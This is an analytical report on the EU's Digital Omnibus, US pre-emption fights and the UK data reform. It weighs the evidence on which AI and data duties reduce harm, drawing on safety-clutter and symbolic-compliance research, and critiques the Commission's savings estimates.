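# Which AI and Data Rules Reduce Harm and Which Are Paperwork: The Evidence for Simplification

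## Which AI and data rules are being simplified

The European Union (EU), the United States and the United Kingdom are rewriting their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and personal data, with the stated aim of reducing the burden on the organisations that must follow them. These rules place legal duties, or requirements, on organisations that build or use AI or handle personal data. A company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to document the software's risks, a website must ask before it tracks a visitor, and a hospital that leaks patient files must tell a regulator. Some requirements are effective safeguards, meaning that removing one while keeping every other rule would increase expected harm. Others are paperwork, which takes effort but could be removed without changing expected harm. Cutting paperwork saves money without reducing anyone's protection, so the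 debate over simplification is largely about which requirements are safeguards and which are paperwork.

The EU's effort began on 19 November 2025, when the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Its AI omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, is already in force. The data omnibus, which would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the cookie rules and the rules on reporting cyber incidents, is still under negotiation.

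### The AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, requires disclosure where people might mistake a chatbot for a person or a deepfake for a recording, and places no specific requirements on most other software. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, have separate duties.

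The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed area, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that a human can oversee it. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements, and monitor the system after sale. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the AI omnibus extended its role to many systems that developers build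 on their own models and to AI inside the largest online platforms.

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers any handling of information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis, which may be the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's interests do not override. It must tell people what it does with their data and answer their requests to see it. It must write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to be risky, and report data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours unless harm is unlikely. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have serious effects on someone. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board. Cookie banners come from a different law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, under which a website generally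 needs consent to store or read anything on a visitor's device.

### The AI omnibus

The official dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both signed the act on 8 July. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. An implementation timeline by Parliament's research service, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the Official Journal. In Parliament's vote, 423 members voted for, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

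Legislators hurried because most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus took effect, and the technical standards that providers needed were not ready. If a provider follows one of these standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without them, the provider has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. In the preamble to the omnibus, Parliament and the Council also blamed member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment procedures, and concluded that the compliance burden had turned out heavier than expected.

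The largest change is a postponement. The duties mostly remain in place, and according to the law firm Cooley, several parts of the Act kept their original dates, including the existing bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the disclosure rules for new systems.

Lawmakers also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. Under the Act, a provider whose system falls in a listed high-risk area can avoid the high-risk duties if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to remove this registration requirement, a change that William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) describes as a significant cut in administrative burden. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the form. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission also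 wanted to remove the duty to train staff in AI and have governments encourage training instead. The adopted text keeps a weaker version of the duty for providers and deployers. Lawmakers added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### The data omnibus

Progress here has been slower. The Council meant to settle its position in June 2026, but took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. Ambassadors looked at a compromise on 7 October without adopting it. They agreed on a 179-page text on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Parliament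 expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament and the Council can start negotiating a final text, with the Commission taking part, only after that. Until they finish, every GDPR duty applies as before. The cookie changes would take longer because they are in a directive, which each state must turn into national law, and the Council would give states 24 months to do so.

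Press accounts differ on whether the Council changed the definition of personal data, which decides what the GDPR covers. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition. Rijo calls the Council's definition "relative", meaning that the same data can be personal for one company and not for another. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary, helps reconcile the two accounts. It reports that the Council left the wording of the definition alone but added an article on pseudonymised data, which is data with the names swapped for codes. The article restores part of what the Commission wanted, because such data would not count as personal for an outside company that cannot work out who is behind the codes. It would count again once the company passed the data to someone who can.

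The Commission had proposed that people set their cookie preferences once, in the browser, and that websites be required to follow them. The Council removed this proposal and chose instead to lengthen the list of purposes that need no consent, such as counting a site's own visitors anonymously.

The table below lists the main requirements in both packages. For the data omnibus, the last column gives the Council's position. A small mid-cap is a company just above the EU's size limits for a small or medium-sized enterprise.

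| Requirement | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Adopted or pending |
|---|---|---|
| Start date of high-risk duties | Delay by up to 16 months | Adopted: 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Registering systems that a provider judges not high-risk | Delete the duty | Adopted: duty stays, with a shorter form |
| AI literacy of staff | Replace the duty with encouragement by governments | Adopted: providers and deployers must take measures to support literacy, but need not guarantee any level |
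| Limits on using sensitive data to check AI for bias | Let more organisations use such data, under a looser test | Adopted: more organisations may use it, only where strictly necessary |
| Plan for monitoring a high-risk system after sale | Drop the mandatory template | Adopted: plan stays; guidance and a voluntary template due by 2 September 2027 |
| Technical documentation | Extend small firms' simplified form to small mid-caps | Adopted |
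| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Grace period to 2 February 2027 | Adopted: grace period to 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in machinery | Not in the proposal | Adopted: machinery law takes over; the Commission must add matching requirements to it, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | Not in the proposal | Adopted: start date 2 December 2026 |
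| Scope of the GDPR (definition of personal data) | Narrow the definition | Pending: keep the wording, add an article on pseudonymised data |
| Legal basis for developing and running AI with personal data | Name legitimate interest as a basis in the GDPR | Pending: same, with safeguards and a right to object in every case |
| Ban on processing sensitive data, as it affects AI | Add an exception for AI development and operation | Pending: exception for incidental data only; delete it when found, or keep it out of outputs |
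| Consent for cookies | Move the rule to the GDPR; make sites obey browser signals; six-month wait after a refusal | Pending: keep the ePrivacy rule with six exempt purposes; no browser signals; four-month wait |
| Reporting data breaches to the regulator | High-risk breaches only, within 96 hours, through one EU portal | Pending: same threshold and deadline, through national portals |
| Answering people's requests to see their data | Make abusive requests easier to refuse | Pending: make unfounded or excessive requests easier to refuse |
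| Telling people how an organisation uses their data | Exempt some low-risk cases | Pending: simplify the duty in some low-risk situations |
| Limits on fully automated decisions | Rewrite the article | Pending: an early Council draft dropped the rewrite |

The entry on automated decisions relies on *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a March analysis by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and the draft may have changed since then. EDRi also reported in March that the Council had dropped a new definition of scientific research, but by October the Council's text included a definition again, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

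### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the dispute is mostly over whether the states or the federal government should regulate. At the start of 2026 the country had no general federal law on AI or personal data, and many states had written their own. Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, would simplify compliance by leaving companies with one set of rules, or in some versions very few rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the freeze on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That September, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a separate bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations.

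In an executive order of December 2025, President Donald Trump then told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous, and asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety and states' own use of AI. The order does not override any state law by itself, because that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

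The UK finished its main data reform earlier. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which amends the British version of the GDPR, became law on 19 June 2025, and its provisions take effect in stages. It gives organisations more freedom to let software make significant decisions alone, provided that they tell the people affected and let them contest the result before a human. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. When someone asks to see their data, the organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Some cookies, such as those for a site's own statistics, no longer need consent. But the Act also requires organisations to provide a way to complain about their handling of data, and it raises the maximum fine for breaking the cookie and marketing rules to the much higher level of the British GDPR.

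### The two cases

The argument for simplification is that, although each law looks reasonable alone, a company has to obey all of them together, often reporting the same event to several authorities on different forms. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the European Commission that regulation holds back European companies, especially smaller technology firms. In November 2024, EU leaders called for "launching a simplification revolution", according to a Council background note on the site of EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The Commission expects its digital package to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

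*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, presents the delay as a chance to assess whether the AI Act works in practice before its heaviest duties begin. Some critics of the Act think the omnibus did far too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real".

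Opponents see the simplification as deregulation. EDRi worries most about the clause on legitimate interest, which it thinks would create a presumption that reusing people's data on a large scale to build AI is acceptable. It wants Parliament and the Council to reject the data omnibus entirely, and to simplify by clarifying existing duties and giving regulators more support. The data protection authorities have objected to particular provisions. In a joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the Commission's new definition of personal data. White reports that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council's decision to keep the old wording resolves much of that objection, but the article on pseudonymised data leaves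 some of it unresolved.

The camps do not divide this neatly. Industry associations, including DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the Council's postponement in June, and Germany complained mainly that the October text protects trade secrets too weakly. The camps also disagree less directly than their tone implies. One cannot tell from the total cost of compliance which duty to cut, or from the importance of a right whether a given form or banner protects it. German officials raised a similar problem in the talks on cookies. According to Rudl, they wanted the Commission to assess the effects of its proposed change before governments took a position on it.

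## How to test whether a requirement reduces harm

A requirement reduces harm only if several things happen in turn. Suppose a rule required companies to test their hiring software for bias every year. Companies have to know about the rule, then run a test that could find a problem rather than just file a report. The result has to change a decision, for example by leading a company to fix the software or stop using it. Finally, that change has to prevent harm that nothing else would have prevented. If the company would have fixed the software anyway because it feared a discrimination lawsuit, the rule did not reduce harm.

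A simple formula puts these steps together:

benefit = H × c × e

H is the yearly harm that would occur without the rule, c is the share of organisations that comply in substance, and e is the share of harm at a complying organisation that only this rule prevents. The formula assumes that complying organisations would otherwise cause about as much harm as non-complying ones. If the most careless companies ignore the rule, the formula overstates the benefit.

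Here is an example with invented numbers. Biased hiring software costs applicants €20 million a year, spread over 1,000 companies. Half of the companies test their software seriously, so c is 0.5, and a serious test prevents a fifth of the harm, so e is 0.2. The benefit is €20 million × 0.5 × 0.2, or €2 million a year. Filing reports costs 900 companies €1,500 each, and enforcement costs the regulator €250,000, for a total of €1.6 million. The rule's benefit exceeds its cost by €400,000 a year.

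Now suppose that only 300 companies test seriously while 900 still file reports. The benefit falls to €1.2 million but the cost stays at €1.6 million (assuming that a serious test costs no more than a superficial one). The government could repeal the rule or enforce it better. If spending another €300,000 on enforcement raised the number of serious testers to 600, the benefit would be €2.4 million and the cost €1.9 million.

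In all of these versions, the rule is an effective safeguard because removing it would increase harm. An effective safeguard can still cost more than it is worth. A requirement is paperwork only if c or e is zero or indistinguishable from zero.

### Requirements that depend on each other

The formula can mislead when one requirement works through another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 companies. Of these, 1,000 use a high-risk AI system, and 100 of those users break the rules. An inspector can visit 50 companies a year, and stopping one violator prevents €100,000 of harm. Without a register of users, the inspector picks from all 10,000 and finds, on average, one violator every two years. With a register, the inspector picks from the 1,000 users and finds an average of five violators a year.

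| Rules in place | Violators found per year | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Register only | 0 | €0 |
| Inspector only | 0.5 | €50,000 |
| Register and inspector | 5 | €500,000 |

The register is a supporting requirement, meaning one that prevents little harm itself but supplies information that another safeguard needs. If the government abolished it and kept the inspector, harm would rise by €450,000. Anyone who studied the register alone would miss this effect and conclude that the register is useless. Its value also depends on violators registering honestly. If none of them did, an inspector who visited only registered companies would find no violators and would do better choosing companies at random.

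Adding the separate effects overstates how much harm the two requirements prevent. Removing the inspector increases harm by €500,000 and removing the register increases it by €450,000, but together they prevented only €500,000. When rules overlap, the same sum understates the harm prevented. If two rules each prevent the same harm, a government can remove either one without consequences, so separate studies would class both as paperwork, but removing both brings back all the harm. This is a particular risk with an omnibus, which changes many duties at once.

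Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, found that the effect of one measure can depend on another. They combined federal data on the staff of 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of each workplace's diversity programmes. The share of women and black men in management rose most broadly after a workplace made someone responsible for diversity, through a plan, a committee or a dedicated post. Diversity training was among the least effective measures, but it did better in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility, which a study of training alone would have missed. However, employers mostly chose their own programmes, so part of the difference may come from how much they already cared about diversity.

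### Safety clutter

In 2018, workplace safety researchers Andrew Rae and colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual work safer. According to the summary in *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), Rae's group thought clutter builds up when organisations duplicate activities that serve the same purpose, apply rules outside the setting they suit (making office staff follow the protocols of high-risk field workers, for instance), or specify simple precautions in so much detail that they become bureaucracy.

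Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits and forms, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that organisations rely on evidence of safety work because prevention is very hard to measure. They also argue that safety work can be necessary even when it prevents nothing, because an organisation that could not show it would struggle to convince outsiders that it was doing enough.

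*Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) suggests finding clutter by asking what an activity is meant to contribute, how anyone knows that it works, and whether everyone involved agrees. Provan describes a mine whose managers were proud of the hundreds of risk cards that workers filled in every day. He and the managers went through about 8,000 cards from one month and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, and the worker used it anyway because the job had to get done.

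*Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga et al., 2022) tested cards of this kind on an infrastructure construction site with about 80 workers. Each card has tick boxes and a small table for hazards, and workers are supposed to fill it in on the spot just before starting a task. After three months of observation, managers enforced the cards for two weeks, then made them optional, then banned them, then made them optional again. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day under enforcement, which was close to full compliance, and around 9 to 11 a day when the cards were optional.

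The researchers saw workers change plans for other reasons, such as a colleague's comment, but never because of a card. The workers' attention to hazards, tools and each other did not differ between the phases. Many workers had filled in their cards before they reached the site, and they often listed protections that nobody put in place. Almost everyone completed the cards, but the cards appear to have prevented no harm.

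The trial also casts doubt on using agreement to test whether a requirement helps. Nobody told the researchers that a card had helped with their own task. Many said the cards would help beginners or people doing riskier jobs, but workers on the riskier jobs did not find them helpful either. A survey could therefore find broad support for a measure that helps no one. During the ban, one crew still filled in cards before a risky and unfamiliar job, to protect themselves from blame if something went wrong.

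This is good evidence against one kind of card on one site. The researchers measured behaviour, not injuries, and their data were too rough to detect very small effects. The trial was too short to show whether the cards gradually teach new workers anything. The wider theory has been tested less. Raheemy and colleagues found few studies since 2018 that set out to identify and remove clutter, and they say a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries still needs more evidence. Provan's claim that clutter makes organisations less safe therefore goes further than the published evidence.

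Their own study drew on three expert focus groups and visits to 11 building sites. It separates "pure" clutter, which has little value however people do it, from "conditional" clutter, which is useful activity that is badly designed or carried out. Repealing the duty is the right answer to pure clutter, but conditional clutter may need only a shorter form or a better-timed check.

### Symbolic compliance

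The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves how to comply. Many set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman argued that companies are especially likely to respond this way when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and has weak enforcement, according to *Organizations and Law*, a summary of her research by Talking About Organizations. These offices and procedures can be useful, but they can also be symbolic, meaning that the company shows attention to the law without changing how it treats people.

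The AI Act's high-risk duties are vague in places and mostly concern procedures, so they have at least two of these features. Nobody can yet tell how strong the enforcement will be, because the duties do not start until December 2027.

Edelman's more troubling claim was that courts come to accept the symbols as proof. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, examined a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded each time a judge treated a company policy or procedure as a sign that the company had not discriminated, and whether the judge had checked that it was adequate. Each policy that a judge accepted without checking was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of the employee winning anything. The odds were about 70% lower for each policy that the judge had examined and found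 adequate, so unexamined policies helped employers almost as much.

In one case, a company told employees in its harassment policy to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but still counted the policy in the company's favour.

The study cannot show that the policies caused the employers to win. A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues think this explains only part of the pattern, since the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. In the diversity research by Kalev and colleagues, giving someone responsibility was associated with real change, so not every internal structure is symbolic.

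For AI, the argument is still mostly theoretical. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that sells an AI system and a customer that uses it. In the model, the seller decides how open to inspection the system will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. The regulator needs evidence to penalise the seller, and openness produces evidence, so the seller is no more open than the minimum standard requires. It also spends too little on safety unless someone else is likely to detect the harm. The customer could detect it, but has less reason to monitor the system if switching suppliers is expensive.

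In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the system causes harm with a probability of 60% if the seller does nothing. With costly switching and no independent audits, the probability is 37%. Cheaper switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. They chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate what real audits achieve. In the model, the effect of incident reporting is the product of the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form and the strength of the enforcement that follows. If either is close to zero, the duty to report does very little, and the register and the inspector depend on each other in much the same way.

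### What each kind of evidence can show

Enforcement records, such as fines and court rulings, show that a violation happened and often how. They can also show which documents an investigator needed to prove it, which helps to identify supporting requirements. They are a poor guide to how common violations are, because a case leaves a public record only if someone notices the harm, complains and refuses to settle. Krieger and colleagues note that most US discrimination complaints never lead to a judicial opinion. A rule may never have led to a fine because everybody obeys it or because nobody checks. The records also don't show deterrence, because a company that decides against a violation leaves no case file.

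Incident counts come closer to measuring harm, but they need to be compared with how much a tool is used. If incidents involving an AI tool rise from 40 to 60 a year while use of the tool triples, the rate per use has halved. Changes in reporting can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a new reporting duty raises the share of incidents that companies report from 10% to 40%, while the true number falls from 200 to 150. The official count would rise from 20 to 60, and the rule would seem to have failed. Counts of minor incidents may also be a poor guide to severe ones. Raheemy and colleagues describe broad agreement among construction safety researchers that deaths and serious injuries need separate study.

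A before-and-after comparison measures whether harm fell once a rule took effect, but other things that affect harm change at the same time. Governments also tend to pass rules after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Comparing organisations under the rule with similar ones outside it helps only if harm would have followed the same trend in both groups without the rule. Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study of 89 Californian state agencies, in which those with affirmative action programmes made slower progress in integrating men's and women's jobs. Those agencies had been more integrated to begin with, so they may have had less room to improve.

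Randomised trials deal with this problem by choosing at random who faces a requirement, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Legislatures rarely impose a law at random, but a regulator can randomise inspections, the wording of a notice or the way companies hire their auditors, as economists did with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. A trial may miss effects that take years to appear, and its results may not apply to a country with weaker regulators or different companies.

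Trials are also nearly useless for measuring rare disasters directly. Suppose an organisation has a severe failure once every 10,000 years on average, and a rule halves that risk. A trial that followed 1,000 organisations with the rule and 1,000 without it for five years would record, on average, less than one failure across both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 450,000 organisation-years of data in each group.

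For such harms, it is more practical to test the steps between the requirement and the outcome. Researchers can check whether anyone read a risk assessment, whether it identified a real problem and whether a decision changed. Because every step has to work, assessments that never change a decision cannot prevent harm by improving decisions, and researchers can establish this without counting accidents. Havinga and colleagues reasoned this way about the risk cards. If assessments do change decisions, researchers still have to show that the new decisions are safer. A document that changes nothing inside the company may still help a regulator, which researchers have to check separately.

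### Who has to prove what

Often nobody has run any of these tests, and people disagree about what to do in the meantime. Those who want to cut a duty point out that nobody asked for evidence when it was introduced. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes a Griffith University researcher who reports that none of the organisations in their study demanded evidence for adding a safety activity. Provan adds that anyone who questions a form risks looking indifferent to safety. If removing a duty requires evidence and adding one doesn't, duties will pile up whether or not they work.

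Others think that removing requirements is the greater danger. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from construction firms, unions, regulators and other bodies, and heard many complaints about clutter. But they describe the consequences of removing it as "empirically untested" and warn that organisations could cut something protective by mistake. RMIT University's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* likewise calls it risky to remove clutter without evidence that this will have no unintended consequences. In healthcare, *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* urges caution before abandoning measures that only appear weak. Removal may also be unfair, because when a government cuts a duty on AI or personal data, the company gets the savings, while any added harm may fall on applicants, patients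 or customers who had no say.

It is often more useful to ask how effective a requirement would have to be to justify its cost than to apply one default to every unproven rule, which would either preserve useless forms or scrap safeguards because nobody had paid for a study. In the hiring example, the rule cost €1.6 million, the harm was €20 million and half of the companies complied in substance. The rule breaks even if a serious test prevents 16% of the harm (1.6 ÷ (20 × 0.5)). People can debate whether 16% is plausible before anyone has measured the effect. If the expected harm were €100 million a year, because of a small chance of a disaster, the threshold would be only 3.2%. A weak safeguard might then be worth keeping, but a requirement that changes nothing would not be, however large the harm.

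In Burnat and Davidson's model, the seller controls much of the information that would reveal whether it has reduced harm. If regulators had to prove that a duty works to keep it, companies would have a reason to withhold that information. Companies that call a duty useless can often show what they spent on it and whether it ever changed a decision, so regulators can reasonably ask for those records. But companies usually cannot show what would happen across a whole industry without the duty. Provan suggests that organisations try stopping an activity as an experiment. A government could similarly suspend a duty for a random group of companies, as long as any resulting harm would be minor and easy to reverse.

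## How the savings from simplification are calculated

The European Commission estimated in detail how much its digital package would save organisations, but not how much harm the affected duties prevent. The savings estimates are in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), SWD(2025) 836, which accompanied both omnibus proposals and is the source of the claim that the package will save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

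That total consists of €1.04 billion in one-off savings and €1.34 billion a year in annual savings over three years. Where the Commission had a range of estimates, it used the highest. Nearly all of the one-off savings come from a change to the rules on switching cloud providers, which has little to do with AI or personal data. Of the annual savings, €820 million come from changes to the cookie rules and about €429 million from changes to the AI Act. The European Commission's *Digital Package*, a public Q&A page, describes the €5 billion as one-off savings, although about four fifths of it comes from annual savings.

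### The standard cost model

The estimates broadly follow the standard cost model, a method that the Dutch government developed in the early 2000s to measure the administrative costs of regulation. An analyst splits a duty into tasks and multiplies:

yearly cost = hours per task × hourly labour cost × organisations affected × times per year

The analyst should leave out work that organisations would do anyway. A company that keeps records for its own purposes saves nothing when the law stops requiring them.

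The clearest example is the duty to register a system that its provider has judged exempt from the high-risk duties. The European Commission started with the 1.65 million EU companies that have at least ten employees, of which 13.5%, or 222,750, use AI. It assumed that a third of these also develop AI, that a tenth of the developers have systems in high-risk areas, and that a fifth of those could claim the exemption. This leaves 1,485 companies, each of which spends 2.5 hours on registration at €40 an hour:

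222,750 ÷ 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 2.5 × €40 = €148,500 a year

Only the number of companies using AI and the approximate hourly cost come from official statistics. The Commission calls 222,750 an upper limit, but the figure leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, including small AI start-ups. The Commission also overstates the saving by counting the 2.5 hours every year, although a provider registers only once. These errors hardly matter, because even a figure ten times larger would be less than €1.5 million for the whole EU. Elsewhere in the document, the Commission values a year of an official's work at €60,000, so its estimated saving would pay for about two and a half officials for a year.

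The standard cost model measures what a duty costs the organisations that perform it. It leaves out the harm the duty prevents and any extra work for inspectors who lose information when the duty is removed. It also misses some burdens, such as when a company abandons a product because its lawyers cannot tell which rules apply. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized companies about the AI Act, 30% reported uncertainty about its scope and rules, while 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures. Clearer guidance might help these companies more than a shorter form, but counting the hours spent on forms would not show this.

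### The AI Act estimates

The table below reproduces the Commission's calculations for the AI Act.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the duty to ensure AI literacy | 1.65 million companies × 13.5% × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay high-risk duties until standards are ready | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million |
| Move supervision of some systems to the AI Office | (117 − 55 officials) × €60,000 | €3.7 million, for public authorities |
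| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps | 25% × €8,000 × 1,250 companies | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems judged not high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
| Total | | €297.2–433.2 million |

Savings from the AI literacy duty make up between half and three quarters of the AI total, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that the duty costs each company €1,000 a year. The European Commission surveyed companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for following parts of the AI Act early, and received 44 responses. About 36% of those who answered the question put their extra yearly cost at up to €10,000, and another 28% put it higher. The Commission argued that the average across the economy would be much lower, because big companies made up a large share of the survey and many companies train their staff anyway. That argument is reasonable, but no calculation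 links the survey to the €1,000 figure. The AI total would fall to €119–255 million if the true cost were €200 and rise to €743–879 million if it were €3,000.

The Commission also refers to a "finding" that the literacy duty does not achieve its objective. But the evidence in its AI chapter is about cost and legal uncertainty. The chapter does not measure what employees know or how they use AI, so its figures cannot show whether training works.

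The estimate for the delay builds on the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act. There, the Commission estimated that the high-risk duties would cost a company that follows standard business procedures at most about €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases. For all providers together, it expected compliance to cost at most €100–500 million a year and verification about €100 million, provided that technical standards were available. It made these forecasts before the law existed, and in 2025 it acknowledged that it still had no reliable calculations of what the AI Act costs businesses.

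The Commission again used the AI Pact survey to estimate the extra cost of complying without standards. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission reports an average of 34% without showing the calculation. Assigning the three groups increases of 80%, 65% and 35% produces 34%, but only if everyone who gave no figure is counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57%, which would raise the estimated saving to €113–340 million. The Commission therefore probably underestimated the saving, although the percentages are consistent with as few as 15 companies having answered.

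The more serious problem is that the estimate counts the saving for too long. Companies bear this extra cost only while the duties apply and the standards are missing. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission proposed that the duties start once standards or other tools were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Yet the €5 billion total includes €204 million for each of three full years, and a delay that ends in 2027 or 2028 cannot save that much through 2029. The Commission also left the ordinary cost of compliance out of its estimate, although companies postpone that cost too during a delay.

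The estimate for small mid-caps contains an arithmetic problem. The Commission started with 38,000 such companies, 41% of which use AI, and again assumed that a third of those develop AI and a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. That gives about 519 companies, but the Commission used 1,250. With 519, the saving falls from €2.5 million to about €1 million. The assumed 25% cut in documentation costs is also a guess, since the documentation duties do not apply yet.

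Companies will save only part of the €148,500 and an unknown part of the €222.75 million, because Parliament and the Council kept lighter versions of the registration and literacy duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

### Cookies, incident reports and the GDPR

The European Commission gave no savings figures for its GDPR changes, because it was "not possible to support these claims with precise figures". The most disputed proposals, such as the new definition of personal data, therefore add nothing to the €5 billion. The Commission instead described the benefits in words, for example that hairdressers and bakers would no longer have to write privacy notices.

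To estimate the savings on cookie banners, the Commission assumed that the EU has 10 million active websites, that 41% of them show a banner, and that each banner costs €400 a year. If half of those sites could drop their banners, businesses would save €820 million a year. A similar calculation for public sector websites gives €320 million. The €400 comes from a 2014 estimate of €900 per website, which the Commission adjusted for inflation and spread over three years. Costs vary widely. Small and medium-sized companies reported €100–2,000 a year, while a business association put the cost for a medium-sized publisher at €100,000–500,000.

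The assumption that half of the sites would drop their banners is also weak. The Commission estimated that 60% of cookies would no longer need consent, but a website must keep its banner if even one of its cookies still needs it. A site that both counts its visitors and tracks them for advertising would save little.

The Commission separately estimated that people spend 334 million hours a year on cookie banners. It valued this time at €3.36–5.6 billion, counting an hour of leisure as worth 30–70% of an hour's pay. The upper figure is wrong, since 70% of the €11.2 billion the Commission started from is €7.8 billion. The €5 billion doesn't include any of this time because it covers only businesses. If cookie banners do little to protect website visitors, those visitors may therefore benefit most from simplifying the cookie rules.

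The estimated saving on incident reporting depends on how many incidents organisations report. The Commission put the cost of a report at €440, based on 12 hours of work, and assumed that a single EU portal would halve it by removing duplicate reports. In 2024, the platform of the EU's cybersecurity agency collected 1,340 reports. With that many reports a year, the portal would save €294,800 annually. The Commission also calculated the saving if 160,000 organisations each reported 1.18 incidents a year, a rate taken from a survey by the internet security company Cloudflare. This second estimate is €41.5 million a year, about 140 times the first, and the Commission used it in the €5 billion total.

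The larger figure compares full reporting through one portal with full reporting through today's separate channels. Organisations would spend more than they do now, because the 1,340 reports they file now cost them only about €590,000. The extra reports would not be a saving, though they might be worth the money if regulators used them to prevent further attacks.

### The missing impact assessment

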